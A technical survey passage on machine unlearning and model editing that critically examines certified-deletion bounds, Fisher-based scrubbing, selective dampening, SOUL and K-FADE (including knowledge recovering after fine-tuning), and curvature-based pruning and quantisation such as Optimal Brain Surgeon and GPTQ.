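Strong convexity controls both unknowns. It means that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some μ > 0, at all weights, so ‖H⁻¹‖ is at most 1/μ. If we delete m of n examples and no example's gradient is longer than B, then D is at most mB/(μ(n − m)), which gives

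Δ = M m²B² / (2μ³(n − m)²).

With M = B = 1 and one deletion from 10,001 examples, reducing μ from 1 to 0.001 raises Δ from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5, because the bound is inversely proportional to the cube of the curvature.

Guo and colleagues get their strong convexity from weight decay on a linear model. For logistic regression with weight decay η, they bound the gradient left over after the Newton step by 1/(η²(n − 1)) and give a tighter bound computable from the data. For least squares, the loss is quadratic, so the Newton step leaves no gradient and no noise is needed.

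These methods add their noise before training, as a random linear term in the loss. Each random term leads to exactly one set of trained weights, and a gradient left over after deletion looks like a slightly different random term. This fails in the toy network because adding a linear term leaves the loss with no minimum, as with the earlier push along the valley.

Sekhari and colleagues' 2021 analysis of convex models also relies on strong convexity and a bounded gradient. Zhang and colleagues point out that these assumptions together confine the weights to a bounded region. If the gradient's length is at most B and the curvature is at least μ, any two allowed weight vectors are at most 2B/μ apart.

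When the minima form a valley, D no longer depends on the number of deletions. Suppose the toy network is trained on two copies of its example and someone deletes one. The minima don't move, but retraining from a different random start might end at (2,½) instead of (1,1), which is 1.12 away. The two networks compute the same function, and the difference between their weights contains no information about the deleted copy, but a proof based on distance still requires enough noise to hide that difference.

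### A Newton certificate for deep networks

Zhang and colleagues replace strong convexity with two changes. They add damping γ to the Hessian, with γ larger than the Hessian's norm, so that every eigenvalue of H + γI is positive. They also keep the weights within a radius C of the origin during training, so that D is at most 2C. Their basic bound is

Δ = 2C(MC + γ)/(γ + h_min),

where h_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H.

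If h_min is zero or negative, the numerator MC + γ is at least as large as the denominator, so Δ is at least 2C. Any two points within a radius C of the origin are at most 2C apart, so the original weights satisfy Δ = 2C without any update. The formula improves on this only if h_min is greater than MC, and in the measured spectra of real networks it is far below MC.

A tighter bound on D wouldn't help. Before substituting 2C for D, the proof gives (½MD + γ)D/(γ + h_min), which is at least D whenever h_min is zero or negative. As γ grows, this expression approaches D because the step shrinks to zero.

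The certificate that needs no Newton step is a known baseline, which *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) calls output perturbation. It shrinks the weights to radius C if necessary, then adds noise scaled to a sensitivity of Δ = 2C. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise is about 9.7C per weight. In a network with a million weights and a total norm of C, a typical weight has size C/1,000, so the noise is nearly ten thousand times larger than the weight it is added to.

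Zhang and colleagues used far less noise in their experiments. They deleted 1,000 random images from each of three classifiers, with M set to 1 and h_min set to 0. The last column below shows the ε that their noise formula gives for those settings at δ = 0.1.

| Network and data | C | γ | Basic bound Δ | 2C | Noise per weight | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, digits | 10 | 1 | 220 | 20 | 0.01 | 49,000 |
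| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 200 | 44 | 40 | 0.001 | 99,000 |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 20 | 2,000 | 40.4 | 40 | 0.001 | 91,000 |

The paper reports ε between 100 and 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1, a guarantee too weak to limit an attacker. Even the values in the table are too low, because the noise formula holds only for ε below 1. The exact condition for Gaussian noise, which the paper also quotes, gives an ε of about 240 million for the first network. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out that the deleted images leak, though none of this shows that they do.

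Zhang and colleagues answer part of this objection. They first set the noise to preserve accuracy, then calculate the ε and δ it achieves. They argue that the certification holds for any choice of M and h_min, though the calculated ε and δ may be imprecise. However, almost any noisy procedure with bounded weights satisfies the definition for some ε and δ, so the certificate establishes nothing beyond those values.

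The theorem's condition on γ is also in doubt. For the digit network, they measured a Hessian norm of about 12, well above the γ of 1 they used. They say a smaller γ still gives a valid, larger bound. That is true only if no eigenvalue is below −γ, and they do not report the most negative eigenvalue.

### What the later theorems and experiments add

The basic bound assumes an exact inverse and an exact minimum. A second theorem adds the error from computing the inverse with LiSSA, and a third adds a term for training that stops early. (The third is needed more often than it seems, because a minimum on the edge of the allowed region can have a non-zero gradient, which the first proof overlooks.)

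Zhang and colleagues later corrected the LiSSA term, which had been missing a factor of γ + L, where L is the largest curvature of any example's loss. With this factor, increasing γ can no longer make the term small. For L = 1, a million weights and a 1% chance of failure, the corrected bound is at least about 140C for any γ. Their reported bounds for All-CNN are as low as 2.2C, so they seem to come from the old formula.

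| γ | Printed bound | Measured distance to retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.2 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 26.2 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.2 |

Damping greatly improves the bound but hardly changes the distance, so most of the improvement comes from the formula rather than the weights. Two perpendicular vectors of length 20 are 28.3 apart, so if both networks reach the maximum norm of 20, their weight vectors have little in common. The retrained weights are too far from the original weights for any small step to reach them.

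As with influence functions, damping this large reduces the update to little more than a small gradient step. For ResNet-18, with γ = 2,000 and 1,000 of 73,257 images deleted, the step in directions of non-negative curvature is at most about seven millionths of the deleted images' average gradient.

The accuracy results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, All-CNN classified 88.0% of the forget set correctly before the procedure and 87.8% after it, compared with 82.7% for a retrained network. On the other two datasets, the procedure moved accuracy on the forget set towards the retrained value by 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points. These changes are no larger than the variation between runs. On the house-numbers dataset, accuracy also fell on the retain and test sets, as it would from noise alone.

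Zhang and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to identify the examples that a model trained on. Its scores were close to those for retrained networks. But even against retrained networks, the attack had an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance), so it is a poor measure of what remains in the weights.

Koloskova and colleagues criticise the method because it requires a smooth loss, which excludes standard ReLU networks, and knowledge of the smallest eigenvalue. A simpler warning sign is that the bound doesn't depend on how many examples are deleted. It is equally large for one image and for half the dataset, so it reflects the size of the allowed region rather than the effect of the deletion. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage for repeated deletion, and removed 10,000 house-number images in ten rounds under the same bound.

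### Many weights and many deletions

Even for convex models, the classical results assume far more examples than weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the number of examples and the number of weights grow in proportion, with a strongly convex penalty to keep the Hessian invertible. It finds that one Newton step is not enough to delete even a single example, but two steps are enough for a few deletions.

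A rough calculation, ignoring constants, shows why. With n examples, the error is about 1/√n after one step and about 1/n after two. Their certificate sets δ to zero and uses a kind of Laplace noise whose length is about p/ε times the error, where p is the number of weights. In their scaling, this noise changes a prediction by its length divided by √n. With n = p = 10,000 and ε = 1, one step changes predictions by about 1, which ruins the model, while two steps change them by about 0.01.

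Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) reply in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* that the extra step results from the definition. They compare the attacker's task with telling apart two overlapping Gaussians, and add Gaussian noise, whose length grows with √p instead of p. In the same rough calculation, one step then changes predictions by only about 0.01. They prove that one step is enough for both privacy and accuracy if the number of deleted examples grows more slowly than about n^¼. They also show that the assumptions of earlier analyses, including Sekhari and colleagues', fail when there are as many weights as examples, even for ridge regression.

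Errors can build up over successive deletions, because each one starts from weights that are already slightly wrong. Guo and colleagues' bound on the leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so noise chosen for ten deletions does not cover a hundred. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few Newton steps per deletion can stop this buildup, even when the deletions add up to a fixed fraction of the data.

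| Can the operator keep the noise-free weights? | What the guarantee covers | Newton steps per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Each released model separately | 1 |
| Yes | The whole sequence of models | 2 |
| No | Each released model separately | 2 |
| No | The whole sequence of models | 3 |

An operator who can't keep the noise-free weights must start the next deletion from the noisy released model, which takes one more step. Shang and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression with 1,200 examples and 300 weights, deleting 300 examples one by one. In the strictest setting, the 300th deletion started about 3,300 times further from the retrained weights than the target allowed. One Newton step reduced the error to 139 times the target, and the final error was 0.03 times the target. The method used less than a hundredth of the computation that gradient descent needed.

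These results don't carry over to deep networks. Shang and colleagues stop when the gradient on the retain set is small, because strong convexity then guarantees that the retrained weights are close. In the toy network, the gradient is zero at every point on the curve ab = 1, however far that point is from the retrained weights. Shang and colleagues leave open the cases of non-convex models and of deletion requests that depend on models already released.

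### Certificates from noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues shrink the trained weights to a radius C₀, then fine-tune on the retain set, clipping the gradient to length C₁ and adding Gaussian noise at each step. Their method doesn't use a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

To see why this works, imagine two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original network and one from the retrained network. They start at most 2C₀ apart. With step size α, a step can push them apart by at most 2αC₁, because neither gradient is longer than C₁. Meanwhile each dose of noise hides part of the gap. After T steps without weight decay, the certificate holds if the noise per step satisfies

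σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + αC₁T)² / (ε²T).

Weight decay helps by pulling the two runs together. The proof doesn't require a smooth or convex loss, and the original training can use any algorithm. Once the network has met the target ε and δ, further training on the retain set can't weaken the certificate, because it never uses the deleted data.

For C₀ = C₁ = 1, α = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the noise is 0.64 per weight at each step, compared with 9.7 for output perturbation at the same ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Over 1,000 steps the noise adds up to about 20 per weight, more than output perturbation adds, but the network can keep training between noise additions.

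They tested the method at this ε and δ on small networks, after deleting a random 10% of the data. In one run on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell almost to zero during the 30 noisy steps, then recovered during ordinary fine-tuning and passed that of retraining after about one epoch. The table shows how many epochs a network of 20,000 weights took to reach each accuracy.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
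|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Output perturbation also achieves most of the saving at 40% and 50%. The advantage was smaller for a classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on public images. On CIFAR-100, this classifier reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs with unlearning and 34 with retraining. Koloskova and colleagues expect larger networks to be harder because the total noise grows with the number of weights.

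### Can a certified network beat retraining?

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue that a worst-case certificate can't guarantee both good accuracy and a large speedup over retraining. Koloskova and colleagues' certificate covers any two starting points within radius C₀, including random weights. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained network reaches a given accuracy in 99% of runs, then at ε = 1 the same procedure must reach that accuracy from random weights in about 97% of runs. The procedure would therefore train a network from scratch just as fast.

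Koloskova and colleagues attribute their fast recovery to useful information that survives the noise. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, which implies that anything the original network had learned can have little effect. Noisy weights may instead be a good starting point for training, or tuning the method's settings may have helped.

Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to a larger network, a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

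The first of their two changes is to split the weight space into k perpendicular blocks and add noise to one block at a time while freezing the others. The noise per weight stays about the same, but each step disturbs fewer weights. In a network with 4.36 million weights, noise of 0.01 per weight has a total length of 21, while the same noise in one of ten equal blocks has a length of 6.6. Every block has received noise by the end, and the privacy losses from the blocks add up to the same overall ε and δ.

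The second change replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained networks. Dolgova and Stich train ten pairs of networks, one on all the data and one with some of it replaced. Both networks in a pair have the same random start and see the data in the same order. This removes much of the valley problem, because matched runs are more likely to end near each other than independent ones. They then choose a distance that should be at least as large as the distance between a new pair with probability 1 − ρ.

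With both changes, the network lost less accuracy during the noisy steps and recovered better than with the second change alone. In an experiment that deleted one whole class from CIFAR-10, block-wise noise reached 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% for retraining. It took 0.85 minutes instead of 46, not counting the calibration runs.

The guarantee now depends on the estimated distance. Dolgova and Stich treat this distance as a condition of the certificate and recommend estimating it again for a different kind of deletion. Ten pairs are very few for this purpose. If all ten fall within the chosen distance, we can be 95% confident only that a new pair would exceed it less than 26% of the time, while the target δ in their experiments is 0.001%. If the estimate is too small, an operator can recalculate ε and δ without repeating the run, but by then the model may already be public.

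## Does curvature-weighted forgetting remove what it targets?

Curvature-weighted forgetting can suppress chosen outputs with little damage elsewhere, but it often leaves the targeted knowledge in the weights. After unlearning with K-FADE, a recent method for language models, for example, 200 steps of further training on related documents brought back nearly all the suppressed knowledge. Like certified deletion, these methods change a trained network using the Hessian or a substitute for it, but without a proven limit on how far the result is from a retrained network.

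### Adding noise where the loss is flat

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, proposed "scrubbing" a network by adding noise to its weights, so that nobody who reads them can tell whether the network was trained on the forget set. Enough uniform noise would achieve this but ruin the network, so they looked for noise that hides the most information about the forget set with the least damage to performance on the retain set.

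Let Σ_h be the covariance of the gap between the network's weights and those that retraining would give, and suppose we add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to both. Under the local quadratic approximation, the noise raises the retain-set loss by ½ tr(HΣ) on average, where H is the Hessian on the retain set and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The average KL divergence between the two noisy networks, which limits what an attacker can learn, is ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h). With a constant c to balance the two aims, we minimise

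½ tr(HΣ) + ½c tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

ΣHΣ = cΣ_h.

If the gap has the same variance s² in every direction, the noise variance v along eigenvector i satisfies h_i v² = cs². The standard deviation of the noise is then proportional to h_i^(−1/4), so it is 100 times as large in a direction with curvature 10⁻⁸ as in one with curvature 1.

The full method takes a Newton step towards the retrained weights, then adds noise. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues replaced H with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, found this too crude for the Newton step, and kept only the noise. The forget set then affects the result only by being left out of the data used to compute the Fisher matrix.

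In their experiments, noise proportional to F^(−1/2) worked better than F^(−1/4), which raises the factor of 100 to 10,000. The same equation gives this exponent if the gap's variance is proportional to 1/h_i instead of constant. That assumption seems more realistic, since the data constrain the weights less in flat directions. The −1/2 exponent also makes the noise less dependent on the coordinates. At (2,½) in the toy network, the diagonal Fisher entries are ¼ and 4, so F^(−1/2) gives noise in the ratio 2 to ½, which is the same percentage of each weight.

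### When the noise leaves the quadratic region

This noise is harmless only while the quadratic approximation to the loss holds. Suppose weight decay gives the toy network's flat direction a curvature of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the noise along the steep direction, with curvature 2, has a standard deviation of 0.01. Scaling the noise by F^(−1/4), with the full matrix F, then gives it a standard deviation of 1 along the flat direction. Under the quadratic approximation, the noise along the flat direction raises the loss by 10⁻⁸ on average. The actual increase is about 0.375, because the noisy weights leave the valley, as samples from the Laplace approximation did.

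The diagonal Fisher hides this valley, as it did in EWC. But the weights of a dead unit have a Fisher entry of zero, so the formula gives them infinite noise unless the implementation caps it. Adding 10⁻⁸ to every entry, for example, limits the noise to 100 times its level at curvature 1, or 10,000 times with the other exponent. Clipping the variance at a maximum also caps the noise. Golatkar and colleagues describe a clamp for another part of their full formula that can diverge, but none for the noise. Even capped noise may reactivate a dead unit, which could not be predicted from the curvature at the original weights.

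The second method, variational forgetting, adjusts the noise while measuring the retain-set loss at the noisy weights, so it relies less on the quadratic approximation of the loss. The table shows error rates after each method was applied to make the model forget 100 images of one class. Lacuna-10 is a dataset of celebrity faces.

| Data | Images tested | Original | Retrained | Fisher noise | Variational |
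|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Forget set | 0.0% | 19.3% | 23.3% | 6.3% |
| | Retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| | Test set | 14.4% | 14.6% | 19.8% | 20.9% |
| Lacuna-10 | Forget set | 0.0% | 15.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| | Retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| | Test set | 10.2% | 10.3% | 14.5% | 13.7% |

Fisher noise hurt the model's performance more on the forget set than on the retain set, so it was partly selective. But some of the forgetting came from general damage to the model, and variational noise on CIFAR-10 hurt performance more on the retain set than on the forget set.

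Scrubbed networks took longer to relearn the forgotten data than networks treated with simpler methods such as fine-tuning, which is a better sign that scrubbing removed information. Golatkar and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the information left in the weights. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, it was about 33,000 nats. Since 0.7 nats is enough to reveal whether the network trained on them, the bound rules out very little.

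### Shrinking selected weights

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup published in 2024, shrinks individual weights instead of adding noise. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, describe the rule. Let F_i be the empirical Fisher's diagonal entry for weight i. SSD selects the weight if

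F_i(forget set) / F_i(retain set) ≥ threshold,

and multiplies it by a number below 1. Lanyon and colleagues used a threshold of 10 and a "dampening constant" of 1. The constant can't be the multiplier itself, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Presumably the multiplier is the constant divided by the ratio, so that a weight with a ratio of 50 keeps 2% of its value.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) changes the weights directly, without damping or inverting a matrix. One advantage is that its choice of which weights to change doesn't depend on how a ReLU network divides its scale between layers, because rescaling a unit changes the two Fisher values it compares by the same factor.

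The ratio can be unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. As with EWC, the Fisher values can be that small once a network is well trained, and the ratio doesn't show how small they are. A weight with Fisher values of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁴ has a ratio of 100, although the difference may be rounding error.

Chance can also make SSD select weights that matter no more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. Suppose each example, in either set, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering to a given weight, with a squared gradient of 0.01 if it does and zero if it doesn't. The weight's true Fisher value is then 10⁻⁵ on both sets. A forget set of 100 images has about a 10% chance of containing an example that matters, and the forget-set estimate is then at least 10⁻⁴, enough to reach the threshold. In a network with a million such weights, SSD would select about 95,000 of them. Adding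 a small γ to the denominator would prevent the first error but not this one, unless γ were comparable to 10⁻⁵.

### One trained network is not enough

Lanyon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers from 75 random seeds per dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every trained network. They first corrected SSD's reference code, which contained the batching error that van de Ven found in a continual-learning library. This error made the original code's output depend on how it shuffled the data.

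The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across trained networks, in percentage points. LFSSD is a variant that measures importance without the loss and rescales the ratios within each layer.

| Method | Whole class: forget | Whole class: retain | Subclass: forget | Subclass: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| SSD, corrected | 21.3 | 9.6 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
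| LFSSD, corrected | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 0.3 |

Lanyon and colleagues describe the corrected code as more stable, which is true of accuracy on the retained classes, but accuracy on the forgotten class became far less stable. They did not retune the settings after the correction, which may be part of the reason. We would expect LFSSD's smaller spread if near-zero loss gradients were causing the instability, though its rescaling could also explain it.

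Many papers run an unlearning method several times on a single trained network, which can't average out differences between trained networks. With the original SSD code, ten runs on one network estimate retain accuracy with a standard error of about 11 points, compared with about 4 for one run on each of ten networks. Estimating the corrected version's average forget accuracy to within one point would take about 1,750 trained networks.

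### Many small steps instead of one

Unlearning methods for language models first used curvature in repeated small updates. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the influence formula for deleting a forget set, θ* + H⁻¹∇ℓ, and points out that it resembles a step of Newton's method. It replaces the single step with many, using Sophia, an optimiser that estimates only the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Sophia divides each weight's average gradient by its curvature, then clips the result so that no weight moves further than the learning rate in one step. Clipping prevents a weight with almost no curvature from taking a huge step, but such a weight often takes the largest step allowed.

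The SOUL paper tests its optimiser on ToFU, a benchmark that teaches a model facts about invented authors and then asks it to forget some of them. One common objective raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. With this objective, the model still answered 73% of forget-set questions correctly after unlearning with a standard optimiser, compared with 10% after SOUL. Retain-set accuracy was 77% with the standard optimiser and 72% with SOUL. With another objective, NPO, both optimisers reached 16% on the forget set, so SOUL's benefit depends on the objective.

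After SOUL with the first objective, a membership inference attack could still identify the forgotten text almost as well as before. The attack's AUC fell from 0.79 on the original model to 0.22. Jia and colleagues count lower values as better, but chance is 0.5, so an attacker who reverses the test gets 0.78. The forgotten text now stands out because the model assigns it unusually low probability. Golatkar and colleagues had warned of this "Streisand effect", in which a poor attempt at forgetting draws attention to the data.

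### Turning the inverse into a limit on outputs

K-FADE, which McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed, gives the inverse a different job. It looks for the change in weights Δ that most increases the forget-set loss for a limited change in the model's outputs on the retain set. The method approximates the increase in loss by g·Δ, where g is the forget-set gradient, and measures the change in outputs by the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is about ½ΔᵀGΔ. The problem is then to

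maximise g·Δ, subject to ΔᵀGΔ ≤ α²,

and the solution is

Δ = αG⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g).

An influence function uses the inverse Hessian to predict where the minimum would move, whereas K-FADE uses an inverse curvature matrix to convert a limit on output changes into a limit on weight changes. This allows long steps in directions where outputs on the retained data barely change, and only short steps where they change a lot. The KL divergence compares the model's outputs before and after a weight change Δ, so at Δ = 0 it is zero and has no first-order term, whether or not training has finished. K-FADE therefore doesn't assume a stationary point or a unique minimum, but it still relies on an invertible matrix and an accurate quadratic approximation of the divergence.

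If g has a component in the null space of G, the problem has no finite solution, because the forget-set loss can rise without limit while the quadratic term in G stays unchanged. McKinney and colleagues therefore add damping.

In the toy network, the damped formula can still change the output it is meant to preserve. Suppose we want to retain the output ab, while the unwanted behaviour depends only on the first weight, so that g = (1,0). With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the formula moves the weights from (1,1) to about (1.71, 0.30). The formula is meant to keep the KL divergence to at most 0.005, but the output falls from 1 to 0.51 and the actual divergence is 0.12. With α = 0.01, the weights move to (1.07, 0.93), and the divergence is 0.000009, within the limit of 0.00005. Taking small steps and recomputing G after each one can keep the weights close to a curved valley.

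K-FADE approximates G with K-FAC or EK-FAC, fitted on the retain set alone. The main experiments use damping of only 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁴, so the step size is the main limit on how far the weights move. On a smaller model, K-FAC and EK-FAC changed retained outputs much less than a diagonal matrix did for the same amount of forgetting. This supports McKinney and colleagues' view that the diagonal used in SOUL leaves out too much.

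### Is the quadratic accurate enough?

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, defend the quadratic approximation on three grounds. It has explained other optimiser behaviour, including how training can remain at the edge of instability. Measurements suggest that the loss is smooth and roughly quadratic near well-trained minima, where unlearning begins. Theoretical analysis also requires some simplification, which earlier analyses of unlearning made too.

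The second argument is the strongest, but it covers only the start of unlearning. Chang and Khanna study updates that lower the retain-set loss and raise the forget-set loss, and they count unlearning as successful when the weights escape from the original minimum. In their tests on artificial Hessians, the weights counted as escaped once their distance from the minimum had grown a thousandfold. A quadratic approximation may predict that the weights will leave the minimum, but not where they will end up or how the network will behave there. Along a direction where both losses have zero curvature, the linearised update predicts no movement.

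Their main prediction did fit a test on a real network. They argue that examples whose curvature points in different directions from the rest are easier to forget, as when a network has memorised noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, then tried to make it forget 10% of the data. After 450 steps, the forget-set loss was 2.5 with a noise variance of 0.1 and 5.6 with a variance of 0.5. These results don't show how much accuracy the network lost on the retained data.

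*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (Thakur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut for successive deletions that relies on a less defensible assumption. It adds damping γ because the Hessian may be singular, then drops a term on the grounds that γ is much smaller than the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. If the Hessian is singular and has no negative eigenvalues, its smallest eigenvalue is zero, so no positive γ can be smaller. In a flat direction, the dropped term would exactly cancel the one that is kept. The rule also repeats at least the full update from the first deletion when the second example is uncorrelated with the first.

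### What K-FADE achieved

McKinney and colleagues first tried to suppress hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, a chat model. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, on which guessing scores about 25%. K-FADE took four steps on biology papers and four on cybersecurity text, recomputed the curvature each time, and changed only some of the weights in layers 3 to 6. Its forget-set loss was a margin between the correct token's score and the scores of the other tokens. The gradient of this loss doesn't fade when the model is confident.

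The two comparison methods are RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text, and ELM, which steers the model towards harmless answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench scores writing quality out of 10. The last column gives the average KL divergence per token from the original model on ordinary instructions.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
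|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods suppressed the answers about equally, and K-FADE changed other outputs least. But K-FADE made the model write gibberish on a small share of prompts, especially those about cell biology, virology and genetics, which include many harmless questions.

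The ToFU results are for forgetting 10% of the authors in the dataset, using a single K-FADE step on Llama 2 7B. SimNPO, included for comparison, doesn't use curvature. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so a value near 1 means the test found no difference. Model utility combines nine measures of retained ability. The last two columns show how closely the model's answers overlap with the reference answers, from 0 to 1.

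| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap, retained authors | Overlap, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

SOUL's score is so low partly because the two papers define forget quality differently. Jia and colleagues test whether the model treats forgotten and retained authors differently, and count a large difference as success. The other paper tests whether the model resembles a retrained one. SOUL fails that test because it sometimes answers with strings of symbols, which a retrained model doesn't do.

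K-FADE's p-value of 0.85 is the best result in the table, but it means only that the test found no difference on one measure. The table also shows each method at the setting with the highest product of quality and utility, and calculating quality requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. K-FADE's single step also damaged many facts it was supposed to keep, which the utility score doesn't reflect. Overlap on retained authors was 0.52, compared with 0.98 after retraining. When asked about a forgotten author's genre, the K-FADE model produced a garbled list of names, while the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer.

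### The knowledge comes back

To test whether the knowledge was gone, McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr models for 200 steps. After RMU or ELM, training on Wikipedia text alone restored the original biology scores. It had less effect after K-FADE, but training on harmless biology papers brought back most of what K-FADE had suppressed. The model is unlikely to have learned the hazardous material from scratch in 200 steps on such papers, so K-FADE had probably left the knowledge in the weights and only made it harder to reach.

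A developer who controls the weights can partly undo the recovery by subtracting the original weights from the unlearned ones and adding the difference to the fine-tuned model. This lowered the biology scores again even after fine-tuning on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's update than with the others. It could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

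McKinney and colleagues state that K-FADE has no formal guarantee. Their argument that it resembles retraining requires linearising the network and assuming that training has converged, and they don't know how much error either introduces. They also present K-FADE as a way for developers to restrict what a model says, not as a way to honour people's requests to withdraw their data.

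## Where do model editors rely on curvature?

Model editors directly change a trained network's weights to remove some of them, store them at lower precision or replace a fact. ROME and MEMIT, two well-known fact editors, invert a curvature matrix from a least-squares problem inside one layer, so flat directions in the network's loss don't prevent the calculation. AlphaEdit and CrispEdit instead look for flat directions and edit the weights along them. CrispEdit has changed thousands of facts with little measured damage, but flatness on a sample of text is weak evidence that an edit is harmless on other text or after many repetitions.

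### Removing one weight

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, derived the formula behind much of this work. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes one weight and adjusts the others to compensate. If θ_q is the weight to remove, the aim is to

minimise ½ΔᵀHΔ, subject to Δ_q = −θ_q.

The solution is

Δ = −(θ_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹),

and the predicted rise in loss is θ_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq). The method removes the weight with the smallest predicted rise, updates the rest and repeats. On three small logic benchmarks, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy.

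The derivation assumes that training ended at a local minimum, and it ignores terms above second order. Hassibi and Stork already knew that H is normally degenerate, especially before much pruning. They used the Gauss-Newton matrix with damping between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, which they interpreted as a penalty on large jumps. In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) explored a version that needs less computation and uses the dominant eigenvectors.

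The toy network shows how a flat direction can make the formula's prediction wrong. Suppose we remove b at (1,1), with γ = 0.01. The formula raises a to 1.99 and predicts that the loss will rise by 0.01, nearly all of it from the damping penalty. But the output falls to zero and the loss rises to 0.5. With γ = 0.001, the predicted rise would be only 0.001. In the quadratic approximation, raising a compensates for removing b, but the network's output is zero if either is zero.

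### One layer at a time

Modern successors avoid this by working on one layer at a time. Let W be a layer's weight matrix, and let the columns of X be the layer's inputs on some sample text. These methods try to change W while keeping the output WX nearly the same. The error ‖ΔW X‖² is exactly quadratic in the change ΔW, with Hessian 2XXᵀ for each row of W, so they don't need to assume that training has converged or that a Taylor expansion is accurate. In the toy network, if we hold a at 1 and consider only b, this layer-wise approach correctly predicts that removing b increases the loss by 0.5.

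Whether XXᵀ has an inverse depends on the inputs in the sample, not on the shape of the network's loss. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) points out that the layer's Hessian therefore stays exact after several rounds of pruning. It also calls the matrix normally degenerate and uses a pseudo-inverse.

In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) used the same formula to quantise language models, which means rounding each weight to a few bits. The rounding error replaces θ_q, and the method adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate. Every row of W has the same Hessian, so one inverse is enough for the whole matrix. This let them quantise a model with 175 billion weights in about four GPU hours.

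Frantar and colleagues set the damping to 1% of the mean diagonal entry, as *MOONSHOT* also does. This was enough for small models. In models with more than a few billion weights, repeated updates to the inverse accumulated numerical errors, and the inverse almost always acquired negative eigenvalues in at least a few layers. The method then adjusted the remaining weights in the wrong directions. Frantar and colleagues fixed this with a more stable matrix factorisation and kept the mild damping. In *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA* (2026), which adds a low-rank correction to the quantised weights, the layer Hessian is singular before damping and can stay badly conditioned afterwards. The method also uses a more stable factorisation, so the damping can be chosen for the quality of the result rather than to make the calculation run.

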